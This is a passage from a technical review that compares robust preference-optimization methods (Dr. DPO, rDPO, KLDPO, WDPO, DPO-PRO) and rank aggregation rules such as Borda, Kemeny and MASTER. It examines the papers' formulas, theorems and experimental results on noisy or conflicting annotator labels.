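of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 5 annotators, 1,000 items and 95% confidence, this is $\sqrt{\ln 400/2000}$, or about 0.055. The figure measures the uncertainty of the estimate and is not itself the radius. If the two most opposed annotators disagree on 30% of the items, the true rate is between about 0.245 and 0.355. With 100,000 items the margin would shrink to 0.005, but the radius would stay near 0.30.

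Annotators do not always repeat their answers, so the rate at which two of them disagree overstates the distance between them. Two people who each independently choose A 70% of the time have identical distributions, and so a distance of zero, yet they disagree on 42% of comparisons. Venkatesh and colleagues recognise that disagreement is only an upper bound in such cases, but they contradict this by giving an exact diameter of 0.32 for two annotators who each make random errors 20% of the time. If the errors are random on each item, the distance is again zero.

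The measurement also depends on who is in the pool, because adding an annotator can raise the highest disagreement rate but never lower it. One person who clicks at random disagrees with everyone about half the time and brings the radius to 0.5, just as someone with sincerely unusual tastes might. The method also needs annotators to label the same items, which rules out datasets that record only one judgement per comparison. Even when several people label each comparison, two members of a large pool may share few items.

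For training, Venkatesh and colleagues minimise the loss for the worst-served annotator, because no mixture of annotators can have a higher loss than its worst member. They say this leaves no radius to tune, though choosing which annotators to include has much the same effect. They also prove that every learning method has an expected error of at least half the diameter in the worst case, because any answer to a disputed item is wrong for some annotator. Their synthetic experiments check the bounds, not the accuracy of a trained model.

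### Too small and too large

When the radius is too small, both methods stay close to ordinary training. Worst-case reweighting then does little to protect views that the pool underrepresents, and favourable reweighting leaves mistaken labels with most of their influence.

A radius that is too large does more harm. In the worst case, a few badly fitted labels dominate training, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the gap on the 70–30 pair shrinks to zero, so the reward model no longer distinguishes a clear favourite from a tie. In the favourable case, training keeps only the labels that already match the model's predictions. Accuracy can rise and then fall between these extremes. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was highest when it discarded 0.5% of each batch, and lower when it discarded less or more. Zhai and colleagues suspect that 0.5% is close to the true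 rate of label errors, but they did not check the labels.

Held-out data can help choose the radius only if their labels are better than the training labels. If the same annotators label both sets, their shared errors appear in both, and a radius that lets the model reproduce those errors will score well. For questions with right answers, testing candidate radii on a few hundred expert-checked comparisons would avoid this. Where annotators differ in taste, the developer first has to decide whose preferences the held-out set should represent.

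## Do these methods improve reward models and language models?

Since 2024, several teams have built divergence neighbourhoods into preference training, mostly by changing the DPO loss. All of them call their methods distributionally robust, but some of the losses give badly fitted labels more weight and others give them less. Gains over plain DPO vary widely between experiments. Nearly all the experiments flipped labels at random, changed the prompts or used another model to supply the preferences, so they give little direct evidence about annotators who disagree.

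### Dr. DPO lowers the weight of surprising labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO". If $\ell$ is the ordinary DPO loss on a preference pair, the new loss is

$$L_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big].$$

This is the favourable KL formula from the previous section, with $\beta'$ in place of $\lambda$. It reweights whole pairs in proportion to $p^{1/\beta'}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice, so badly fitted labels lose weight.

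Wu and colleagues' formula picks the distribution with the highest average log-likelihood, and therefore the lowest loss, although they describe the method as optimising against the worst case. In their example, a correct label has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped one has a loss of 1.0. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the weights change from 1 and 1 to about 2 and 0, and the total loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2.

The same confusion affects their theorem, which they present as an upper bound on the loss under an ideal, correctly labelled distribution. The proof gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood, and therefore a lower bound on the loss. The theorem therefore does not limit how badly the model could fit the ideal data.

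The method can still work. DPO training starts from the reference model, so at first every recorded choice has probability $p = 0.5$ and every pair has the same weight. Once the model has learned a pattern that most labels share, labels that contradict it lose influence. At $\beta' = 1$, the default, a label's effect on the score gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so training concentrates on pairs with $p$ near 0.5.

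*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that Dr. DPO fails a stricter test of robustness, in which a flipped label's influence must vanish as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong. The proof averages the weights to one over the flipped labels alone, so a single flipped label keeps the weight it has in DPO. But the same label would have almost no weight among many well-fitted labels, so the result matters most when a batch is small or contains mainly bad labels.

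Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpful–harmless dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 40% of pairs. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the model's implied reward is higher for the response the annotator chose. The win rate is the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reply to the dataset's chosen reply. The next subsection explains rDPO.

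| Method | Accuracy, no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 62.27 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.72 | 62.53 | 60.56 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 65.38 | 64.19 | 62.65 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every noise level. Its lead over DPO was already 2.6 points with no added flips and grew only to 3.6 points at 40%, so most of the lead does not come from resisting the flips. From no added flips to 40%, accuracy fell by 8.4 points for DPO, 7.4 for Dr. DPO and 7.3 for rDPO. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original data already contain wrong labels, which Dr. DPO discounts. That is plausible, but the test labels come from the same dataset, so a higher score could also reflect closer agreement with the annotators' shared habits.

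The win rates are harder to interpret. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points after the researchers reversed 40% of the training labels, a change that should not improve a model. A rise of this size suggests that the win rate varies considerably for reasons unrelated to the method, and the table gives no error margins. On the larger Llama 2 13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 60.5% for rDPO and 59.1% for DPO.

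Wu and colleagues also argue that ordinary DPO is robust to poor responses in the data used to build the reference model, provided $\beta$ is small. On film reviews from IMDb, $\beta = 0.01$ did better than $\beta = 0.1$ when all of that data was low quality. This shows robustness to a weak reference model, not to conflicting annotators. Lowering $\beta$ may even make conflict more harmful, because a divided vote then has a larger effect on the model.

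### Provably robust DPO needs a flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use an explicit error model instead of a neighbourhood. They assume that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$, below one half, of being the reverse of the true preference. Their method, rDPO, combines the loss of the recorded label with the loss of its reverse:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{recorded}} - \varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

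This removes the effect of the flips on average. Suppose the true label has loss $a$ and its reverse has loss $b$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the dataset contains the true label, and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)a - \varepsilon b$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it contains the reverse, and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)b - \varepsilon a$. The terms in $b$ cancel in the average, which leaves $(1-2\varepsilon)a$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives $a$, the loss on the true label.

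In ordinary DPO, a label pulls on the score gap with a force of $1-p$. Working out the gradient of the rDPO loss gives

$$1 - p + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

so rDPO adds the same amount to every label's pull. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that amount is one third. Consider again the ten comparisons in which the model gave nine labels a probability of 82% and the dissenting label 14%. The dissenting label pulls 4.8 times as hard as each of the others in DPO, and 2.3 times as hard in rDPO. It loses relative influence, but unlike in Dr. DPO, its own pull never fades.

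Because of the added constant, a label in rDPO keeps pushing the scores of the two responses apart however large the gap becomes, whereas in DPO it stops doing so once the model fits it well. For a pair with only one label, no finite score gap is best, so the gap grows until other pairs or the limits of the model stop it.

For the 70–30 vote, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gives a gap of 1.61, the same as CrowdBT gives when every annotator's reliability is 0.8. If the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 or more, the method treats all 30 dissenting votes as flips and the gap grows without limit.

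Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

for $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, the bound is five times as large as with clean labels, so matching the clean bound takes 25 times as much data. The theorem applies to a simplified language model whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and it treats the flip rate as known. In practice, the researchers tune $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation.

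Wu and colleagues found that rDPO was less than a point more accurate than DPO when up to 10% of preferences were flipped, and about two points more accurate when 30% or 40% were. Dr. DPO did better than rDPO without needing the flip rate, but Wu and colleagues developed Dr. DPO themselves.

### The KL and Wasserstein versions of robust DPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which a developer trains a model on one population's preferences and then releases it to another. The method minimises the largest DPO loss over distributions close to the training distribution, allowing prompts, responses and labels all to vary.

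Their KL version, KLDPO, trains on the weighted loss

$$L_{\text{KLDPO}} = \sum_i q_i \ell_i, \qquad q_i \propto e^{(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})/\tau},$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss and $\tau$ controls the strength. Badly fitted labels gain weight, the opposite of what happens in Dr. DPO. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this work as an extension of Dr. DPO, but a developer who switched from one KL method to the other would reverse the treatment of every dissenting label.

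Xu and colleagues used values of $\tau$ between 0.005 and 0.1 in their benchmark tests. These values are extreme if one applies the printed formula directly. At 0.005, a label whose loss is just 0.05 higher than another's would get about 22,000 times the other's weight, so each update would depend on very few pairs.

The Wasserstein version, WDPO, allows the content of the data to move. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the researchers approximate it with a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to its inputs:

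$$L_{\text{WDPO}} = \bar{\ell} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \nabla_{z}\ell_i \rVert^2},$$

where $z$ stands for a prompt with its two responses and label. Every pair keeps its ordinary weight in the first term. For a fixed label, however, the gradient in the second term is proportional to $1-p$, so badly fitted labels contribute more to the penalty. If the ten comparisons are otherwise equally sensitive to changes in the text, the dissenting label supplies 72% of the sum under the root.

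Xu and colleagues prove that both robust estimates approach their targets at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust estimates and four times as much for DPO. They say it is still an open question whether a better analysis could improve the robust rate.

They tested the methods in three ways:

- GPT-2 learned from preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, and the evaluation gradually shifted the reward towards anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training, but it deteriorated as the emotions shifted, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable.
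- Llama-3.2-1B learned from pairs of objectives, such as correctness and helpfulness, scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five objectives in the evaluation, three of which were absent from training.
- Larger Llama models learned to prefer the response that ArmoRM scored highest out of ten to the one it scored lowest. On the 8B model, KLDPO with $\tau = 0.01$ raised the score on an instruction-following test from 62% to 75% and on a mathematics test from 3% to 22%, but lowered it on a multistep reasoning test from 44% to 36%.

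The emotion test isolates a change in preferences most clearly, because the researchers controlled the reward. The benchmark test is less informative because its main results omit the models' scores before preference training. It is therefore unclear whether KLDPO added more to the 8B model's mathematical ability or did less damage to its existing abilities. None of these tests contains conflicting human labels. In each test, the training preferences came from a single reward function, sometimes with random choices added.

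### Robustness to changed prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, want a model to keep working when prompts differ from those in training. They apply a total variation neighbourhood to both stages of RLHF and to DPO. For the reward model, the loss is

$$\min_r \; \max_{Q:\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,F)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big],$$

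where $F$ is the training distribution. The algorithm solves the inner problem separately for each batch of pairs.

Although the stated aim concerns prompts, this formula reweights whole pairs, including their labels. It raises a pair's weight when the loss is high, whether because the prompt is unusual or because the annotator disagreed with the others. At $\rho = 0.2$, the worst-fitted pair gains 20% of the batch's total weight, and the best-fitted fifth of the batch loses all of its weight. At $\rho = 1$, the reward model trains on only one pair from each batch.

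The reinforcement learning stage comes closer to the stated aim. In this stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the method gives more weight to prompts whose reward is low after the usual KL penalty. This stage uses no labels, so it cannot correct conflicts between annotators that the reward model has already learned.

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B reward models on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, without adding label noise. They tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The table shows percentages with standard errors from five runs. The average covers the two categories shown and two others, ordinary chat and safety.

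| Radius | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The best average gain is 0.6 points, about one standard error. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, just under two standard errors, while difficult chat fell by 2.5 points, more than three standard errors. Performance collapsed at larger radii, as one would expect if the worst-fitted pair in a batch is often mislabelled.

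A separate breakdown of the reasoning scores by subset is weak evidence because it comes from one run per setting. At $\rho = 1$, that run scored above 70% on all seven subsets, although the average reasoning score over five runs was 44.7%.

Robust DPO behaved differently. Its score on held-out Unified-Feedback data rose from 60.9 to 64.5 as the radius $\rho$ grew from zero to one. On MT-Bench, where the prompts differ from the training prompts, it rose from 61.1 to a peak of 64.4 at $\rho = 0.4$. On the HHH Alignment dataset it rose from 69.2 to 70.6 at $\rho = 0.8$, then fell to 64.5 at $\rho = 1$. The improvement on Unified-Feedback is surprising, because protecting a model against unfamiliar data usually makes it somewhat worse on familiar data. High-loss pairs may produce the improvement by causing larger updates, which would have an effect similar to raising the learning rate.

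In the reinforcement learning stage, with 5,000 training examples, a radius of 0.1 raised the HHH Alignment score from 66.9 to 68.1 and the MT-Bench score from 59.9 to 61.6. A radius of 0.2 lowered both slightly, and larger radii gave no clear pattern. These experiments offer modest evidence of robustness to new prompts, but they do not test robustness to annotators with opposed views.

### DPO-PRO changes only the label probabilities

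Kim and colleagues object that varying whole examples protects against improbable prompts and responses, although the developer controls how the dataset gets its prompts and responses. In their method, DPO-PRO, only the probability of the label varies. Let $q$ be the estimated probability that response A is better than B, for example the share of votes for A. The neighbourhood contains every probability $p$ that satisfies

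$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

The worst case moves $q$ by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ towards the response that the model currently ranks lower, stopping at 0 or 1. This gives more weight to the side of each pair that contradicts the model, without changing the pair's total weight.

The difference between the losses of the two possible labels equals the score gap $d$. Unless the worst case reaches 0 or 1, the robust loss is therefore

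$$L_{\text{DPO-PRO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|d|.$$

Penalizing the absolute size of the gap can keep it at exactly zero. At $\rho = 0.1$, this happens for every vote closer than about 65–35, so DPO-PRO treats a 60–40 majority as a tie.

A unanimous vote receives no penalty, because $q(1-q)$ is then zero. A pair with a single label also receives no penalty, so DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO on a dataset with one human judgement per comparison. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing such labels with slightly less certain ones, but this gives every pair the same uncertainty, whether or not annotators would have disagreed about it.

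They tested Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and Llama 3 8B on a public health task. In both, they mixed each preference probability with its reverse, with weight $\alpha$ on the reverse. The UltraFeedback preferences came from the Eurus reward model, which was also used to compute one of the two UltraFeedback win rates below. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for the other win rate and for the health task. The ranges for DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback cover three radii between 0.008 and 0.1.

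| Test and judge | Noise $\alpha$ | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, reward model | 0 | 29.80 | 29.40 | 27.20–32.56 |
| | 0.3 | 28.23 | 29.14 | 27.04–27.76 |
| | 0.6 | 21.77 | 21.36 | 22.02–24.06 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 43.77 | 44.85 | 40.33–43.24 |
| | 0.3 | 36.19 | 38.84 | 33.33–35.17 |
| | 0.6 | 26.97 | 25.51 | 27.97–28.98 |
| Health task, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
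| | 0.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |

On the reward-model measures, DPO-PRO performs worse than both DPO and Dr. DPO at $\alpha = 0.3$, although Kim and colleagues claim that it performs best at every noise level. On UltraFeedback, it performs best according to both judges only at $\alpha = 0.6$.

That setting is unusual because the noise reverses the majority. A 90–10 preference for A becomes 42–58, so a model that learns the labels well learns to prefer B, the wrong answer. All the training probabilities lie between 40% and 60%, which DPO-PRO treats as ties at $\rho = 0.1$, so in theory the model should stay near its starting point. Ignoring such labels is right, but a developer could get the same result by skipping preference training.

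In the health task, a language model writes a rule for deciding which mothers in an Indian health programme should receive a limited number of calls. The researchers used a simulation based on 2,100 real participants to compute the call schedule that each rule implied. GPT-4o-mini then chose between this schedule and the one produced by a rule from the training data. The training preferences also came from GPT-4o-mini, which judged each of 9,500 pairs of rules ten times. No health workers supplied labels or judged the results.

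The noisy health result is weaker support for DPO-PRO than it appears, because adding noise raised DPO-PRO's win rate by 28.6 points and Dr. DPO's by 14.8, and neither method should benefit from worse labels. The table gives no error margins, and the dataset has only 190 distinct instructions. Even if all 190 were in the test, each win rate would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so DPO-PRO's nine-point lead over Dr. DPO would be within two standard errors of the difference. The 28.6-point rise is too large for sampling error to explain and may reflect variation between training runs.

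It is also unclear whether Kim and colleagues used the original Dr. DPO as their baseline. Their appendix gives its loss as $\beta'\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\ell/\beta'}]$, which is the worst-case formula and so the opposite of the original method. The UltraFeedback results are inconclusive. Under both judges, Dr. DPO had a higher win rate than plain DPO at $\alpha = 0.3$ and a lower one at $\alpha = 0.6$, as one might expect of the original. But the judges disagreed about which method was ahead without added noise, and at $\alpha = 0.6$ Dr. DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO. They also processed two pairs at a time on UltraFeedback, so unless they pooled losses across batches, Dr. DPO could compare each pair with only one other.

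### Random flips favour methods that enlarge the majority

Applying each loss to the same 70–30 vote shows how much the test conditions matter. The score gap for each loss is the value that minimizes that loss.

| Method | What may vary | Effect on badly fitted labels | Setting | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | None | – | 0.85 |
| Dr. DPO | Weights of whole pairs | Lose weight | $\beta' = 2$ | 1.69 |
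| rDPO | Nothing, but assumes flips | Lose relative influence | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 1.61 |
| KLDPO | Weights of whole pairs | Gain weight | $\tau = 1$ | 0.42 |
| WDPO | Content of the data | Gain some influence through the penalty | – | 0.85 or less |
| Total variation DPO | Weights of whole pairs | Gain weight | $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.41 |
| DPO-PRO | Label probability | Gain weight within the pair | $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.22 |

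If everyone prefers A and the researcher then flips 30% of the labels, the votes split 70–30, but the correct gap is large. Dr. DPO and rDPO enlarge the gap, which brings it closer to the correct one, while the worst-case methods move it further away. If instead nobody made a mistake and 30 of the 100 annotators really prefer B, the votes are the same, but a gap of 1.69 overstates the agreement and gives little weight to those 30 people's preferences. Researchers cannot detect this harm in an experiment with random flips, because they count every dissenting label they created as an error.

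Random flips also differ from real mistakes because they are independent of one another and equally common on easy and difficult pairs. If most annotators share an error, such as favouring responses with broken links, the model will fit their labels well, and Dr. DPO will give less weight to the correct labels from the few who noticed. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, also lists systematically wrong labels as a limitation of worst-case DPO.

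*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a loss with a separate flip probability for each example, rather than the same flip rate for every pair. This can represent errors that are more common on difficult pairs. At a probability of 0.5 the label has no effect, and above 0.5 training can push towards the reverse of the recorded choice. The method still treats a sincere minority preference as a possible flip, so a probability above 0.5 could turn that preference into evidence for the other response.

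None of the experiments described in this section used annotators' identities. RE-PO's test on MultiPref did, but RE-PO relies on an explicit error model. The comparison of Dr. DPO with DPO used human labels from Anthropic's dataset, but GPT-4 judged the replies. Wu and colleagues defend this by citing an agreement rate above 80% between GPT-4 and human evaluators. That rate measures agreement with people in general, so it doesn't show whether annotators who were outvoted would accept the resulting model.

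### The cost on clean data

A robust method may do worse than ordinary training when the labels need no correction. This effect is hard to measure because real preference data always contain some noise, and "no noise" in these experiments usually means only that the researchers added none.

Dr. DPO did not have this drawback on Anthropic's data, where it beat DPO on both accuracy and win rate before any flips. In the health task, however, its win rate without added noise was 15 points below DPO's. rDPO was slightly more accurate than DPO on Anthropic's unflipped data, but its win rate was 2.2 points lower. DPO-PRO fell furthest behind DPO, by almost 20 points in the health task, but the size of that gap is unreliable because noise had an odd effect there.

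The formulas imply one drawback of worst-case training, which is that the model learns a weaker preference than the annotators hold, even when every label is accurate. For example, if the true preference is 90–10, the correct score gap is 2.20, but DPO-PRO at $\rho = 0.1$ aims for 1.42.

DPO-PRO's results also depend on choosing $\rho$ to suit the noise level, which a developer who has only the noisy labels does not know. Under the Eurus reward model, DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.008$ beat DPO by 2.8 points on UltraFeedback without added noise, but by only 0.3 points at $\alpha = 0.6$. With $\rho = 0.1$, it lost to DPO by 2.6 points without added noise and won by 2.3 at $\alpha = 0.6$.

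## Can rankings be combined with no probability model at all?

The methods so far give every item a score and use the scores to predict how often annotators will prefer it. Voting rules make no such prediction and use only each annotator's ordering of the items, so a wrong formula for choice probabilities cannot distort the result. They still need an assumption about annotators to produce the true ranking as well as a fair compromise.

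### Borda and Kemeny can pick different winners

A Borda count gives an item one point each time an annotator ranks another item below it, then sorts the items by total points. If annotators rank different subsets of the items, the share of comparisons each item won can replace its points. Kemeny's rule, from 1959, picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the annotators' rankings, measured as total Kendall's tau distance. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) had language models rank one another's answers to each question, and Kemeny's rule gave the closest and most stable match to human rankings of the rules tested.

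Suppose 55 annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Under Borda, A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45, so B comes first. Under Kemeny, the order A, B, C conflicts with each of the 45 annotators on two pairs, for a total of 90 disagreements. Borda's order (B, A, C) has 100 disagreements, and the order B, C, A has 110. The other three orders have more, so Kemeny puts A first.

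Bradley–Terry gives the same order as Borda here if every pair has the same number of comparisons. A higher score then always means more expected wins, and at the best fit each item's expected wins equal its actual wins, which determine the Borda order. B's fitted score is 0.53 higher than A's, so the model predicts that B will win 63% of their comparisons, although 55% of the annotators prefer A.

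Both winners are defensible, A because a majority prefers it to each alternative and B because nobody ranks it last. But B's Borda win depends on C, which every annotator ranks below B. Without C, A would win 55–45. The Bradley–Terry result also depends on how often the developer requests each comparison. If annotators compared B with C less than one eighth as often as each of the other pairs, the model would put A first, even if their opinions stayed the same. Kemeny's rule, applied to the available comparisons, would put A first in either case.

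### MASTER and its condition

*Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) extends Kemeny's idea to annotators who each rank only some of the items. Its maximum score estimator, MASTER, picks the ranking that agrees with the most within-annotator comparisons. An annotator who ranks four items supplies six comparisons, and a tie between two items counts for neither order. If annotators give ratings, MASTER compares ratings only within the same person, so it does not matter that one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 9.

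MASTER's main condition is that there is a single true ranking such that, for every pair, every annotator is more likely to favour the better item than the worse one. The margin can be as small as 51–49, and it can vary between annotators and pairs. Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce satisfy this condition, but so do many patterns that neither can fit. For example, suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C only 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates imply that A beats C 84% of the time, whereas MASTER requires only that A beat C more than half the time.

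The method works because putting the better item of any pair higher increases the expected number of agreements. It gains one agreement from each annotator who favours that item and loses one from each who favours the other, so the expected gain is the sum of the annotators' margins, which the condition makes positive. The true ranking orders every pair correctly, so no other ranking has a higher expected total. This argument needs only the sum of the margins to be positive for each pair. It still holds if nine annotators are right 80% of the time and a tenth is right only 20% of the time.

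In the 55–45 example, the 45 annotators violate the condition if they hold their views consistently. No ranking can match both groups on A against B, so MASTER has no true ranking to recover. It still returns A, B, C, but as a majority decision.

It may be impossible to tell this from the data alone. Suppose instead that all 100 annotators are alike and agree that B is slightly better than C, but each has a 55% chance of judging A far better than both and a 45% chance of judging it far worse. They would also produce about 55 rankings of A, B, C and 45 of B, C, A. This population satisfies the condition, and its true ranking is A, B, C. Only repeated judgements from the same people could distinguish the two cases.

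Zhang and Chen also assume that all the underlying scores are independent, both between annotators and between the items one annotator ranks. MASTER therefore cannot correct for habits that annotators share, and more labels only reinforce the resulting errors.

### How quickly the error shrinks

With $n$ items, let $\bar{N}$ be the average number of annotators who rank any given pair and $L$ the largest number of items that one annotator ranks. Let $q$ be the smallest margin, so that 60–40 gives $q = 0.2$. If sampling is random and not too uneven, and $L$ is small, the ranking error is at most of order

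$$\frac{L \log n}{n\,\bar{N}\,q^2}.$$

Doubling the number of annotators per pair halves this bound, and halving the smallest margin quadruples it. The bound leaves out constants, so a developer cannot use it to calculate how many labels to buy. It also depends on the least reliable annotator's hardest pair, though Zhang and Chen's main theorem reduces this dependence by using a distance that gives less weight to mistakes on close pairs.

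They prove that no method can do better in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. However, this result covers only very sparse data. With 100 items, the theorem's condition allows at most 26 pairwise comparisons, whereas their simulations use 10,000.

### Searching for the best order

If the majorities contain no cycle, finding the best ranking is easy, because one order agrees with all of them. If they contain a cycle, any ranking has to overrule at least one majority, and the best ranking overrules the smallest total margin. Finding it is NP-hard when many cycles overlap, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. A hundred items have more than $10^{157}$ possible orders. Under MASTER's condition the true probabilities contain no cycle, but chance can easily create cycles in the observed majorities when each pair has only a few comparisons.

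Borda gives a quick approximation. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, cite a guarantee that sorting items by their losses produces at most five times the minimum disagreement when every pair has comparisons. In the 55–45 example, Borda is far below that limit, with 100 disagreements against a minimum of 90.

Zhang and Chen use a different starting point. They give each item a score $s_i$ and replace the all-or-nothing count of agreements with a smooth curve, so that ordinary gradient methods can improve it:

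$$\sum_{i<j} \big(n_{j \succ i} - n_{i \succ j}\big)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j - s_i}{h}\right),$$

where $n_{j \succ i}$ is the number of annotators who ranked $j$ above $i$. The number $h$ controls the smoothness. For a score gap of 0.2, the curve is at 0.55 when $h = 1$ and at 0.98 when $h = 0.05$, close to the 1 that a full agreement would count. The algorithm lowers $h$ in six steps from 1 to 0.01 and starts each step from the previous solution. It also fixes the spread of the scores, because otherwise it could cancel any change in $h$ by rescaling them.

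A local search then refines the order. It takes three neighbouring items, tries all six ways of arranging them and keeps the best one if it increases the number of agreements. After each improvement it returns to the start of the list, and it stops when rearranging three neighbours can no longer add agreements. The search can miss the best ranking, but the error bound holds for any ranking with at least as many agreements as the true one. In Zhang and Chen's simulations, the algorithm found such a ranking more than 95% of the time.

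### Simulations with 100 items

Zhang and Chen simulated six kinds of data. Each dataset with 100 items had 10,000 annotators, who each gave either one comparison or a ranking of three to five items. The table shows the average percent ranking error over 100 datasets. The parametric method is Bradley–Terry for single comparisons and Plackett–Luce for longer rankings.

| Data | How annotators choose | Borda | Parametric | MASTER |
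|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single comparisons | Accuracy varies between 55% and 95% | 8.94 | 6.37 | **2.25** |
| Single comparisons | More accurate within two groups of items than across them | 12.52 | 8.65 | **1.66** |
| Single comparisons | Bradley–Terry is true | 7.10 | **3.76** | 6.48 |
| Rankings of 3–5 | One half of the items has ten times as much noise | 34.03 | 20.41 | **8.90** |
| Rankings of 3–5 | Poor items sometimes get a very high score | 32.23 | 4.35 | **0.07** |
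| Rankings of 3–5 | Plackett–Luce is true | 35.74 | **2.37** | 5.81 |

In the first row, MASTER puts about 111 of the 4,950 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 315 for Bradley–Terry. When the parametric model is correct, MASTER's error is 1.7 times that model's error for single comparisons and 2.5 times for longer rankings. Zhang and Chen call the loss on single comparisons slight, but it persists with more items and more data. At 500 items, the errors are 3.02% for MASTER and 1.75% for Bradley–Terry.

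Borda does badly on the longer rankings because 80% of the annotators see items from only one half of the list. A strong item is mostly compared with other strong items, so its share of wins is not much larger than that of a weak item compared mostly with weak ones.

None of the six settings tests whether MASTER works when there are lasting differences between annotators. In the first, each annotator's accuracy is a random number between 55% and 95%, but each gives only one answer, so the data are statistically identical to data from annotators who are each right 75% of the time on every pair. In the longer rankings, the extra noise depends on the item and affects every annotator in the same way.

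The first setting also suits MASTER. If every comparison has the same 75% chance of being right, the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most comparisons, so MASTER is the maximum-likelihood method for these data. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that upsets become rare as the gap between two items grows. In this setting, the worst item beats the best one a quarter of the time, and each such upset has a large effect on the scores. Real annotators probably find extreme pairs easier than close ones, which would reduce MASTER's advantage. The results show that dropping the Bradley–Terry curve can help when the curve is badly wrong but clearly hurts when it is right.

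### Sushi and tennis

In the sushi data used to test CoarsenRank, 5,000 people each ranked 10 of 100 types. Without any random replacements, the rankings that MASTER and Plackett–Luce produce from these data have a Kendall correlation of 0.81. This correlation equals one minus twice the ranking error, so the two methods order 9.5% of pairs differently, or about 470. They agree on the top two types, both fatty tuna, but Plackett–Luce puts ordinary tuna third and MASTER puts it eighth.

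Zhang and Chen prefer to rank ordinary tuna eighth, because it loses to each of the seven types above it and beats the two just below. Three of those losses are by 49% to 51%. On average, only about 45 people ranked both types in a pair, so a share near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. There is no independent reference order in the data, so we cannot tell from them which method is more accurate.

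The prawn kurumaebi illustrates a weakness of the local search. MASTER ranks it tenth, six places below a tuna roll, although 80% of people preferred the prawn to the roll. If every pair had the same number of votes, moving the prawn up to third would increase the total agreement. But it would first have to pass three types that narrowly beat it, and a search that rearranges three neighbours at a time would reject those moves. Zhang and Chen do not give the number of votes behind each percentage, so the actual counts may justify tenth place. They suggest that simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse order on the way to a better one, might improve the search.

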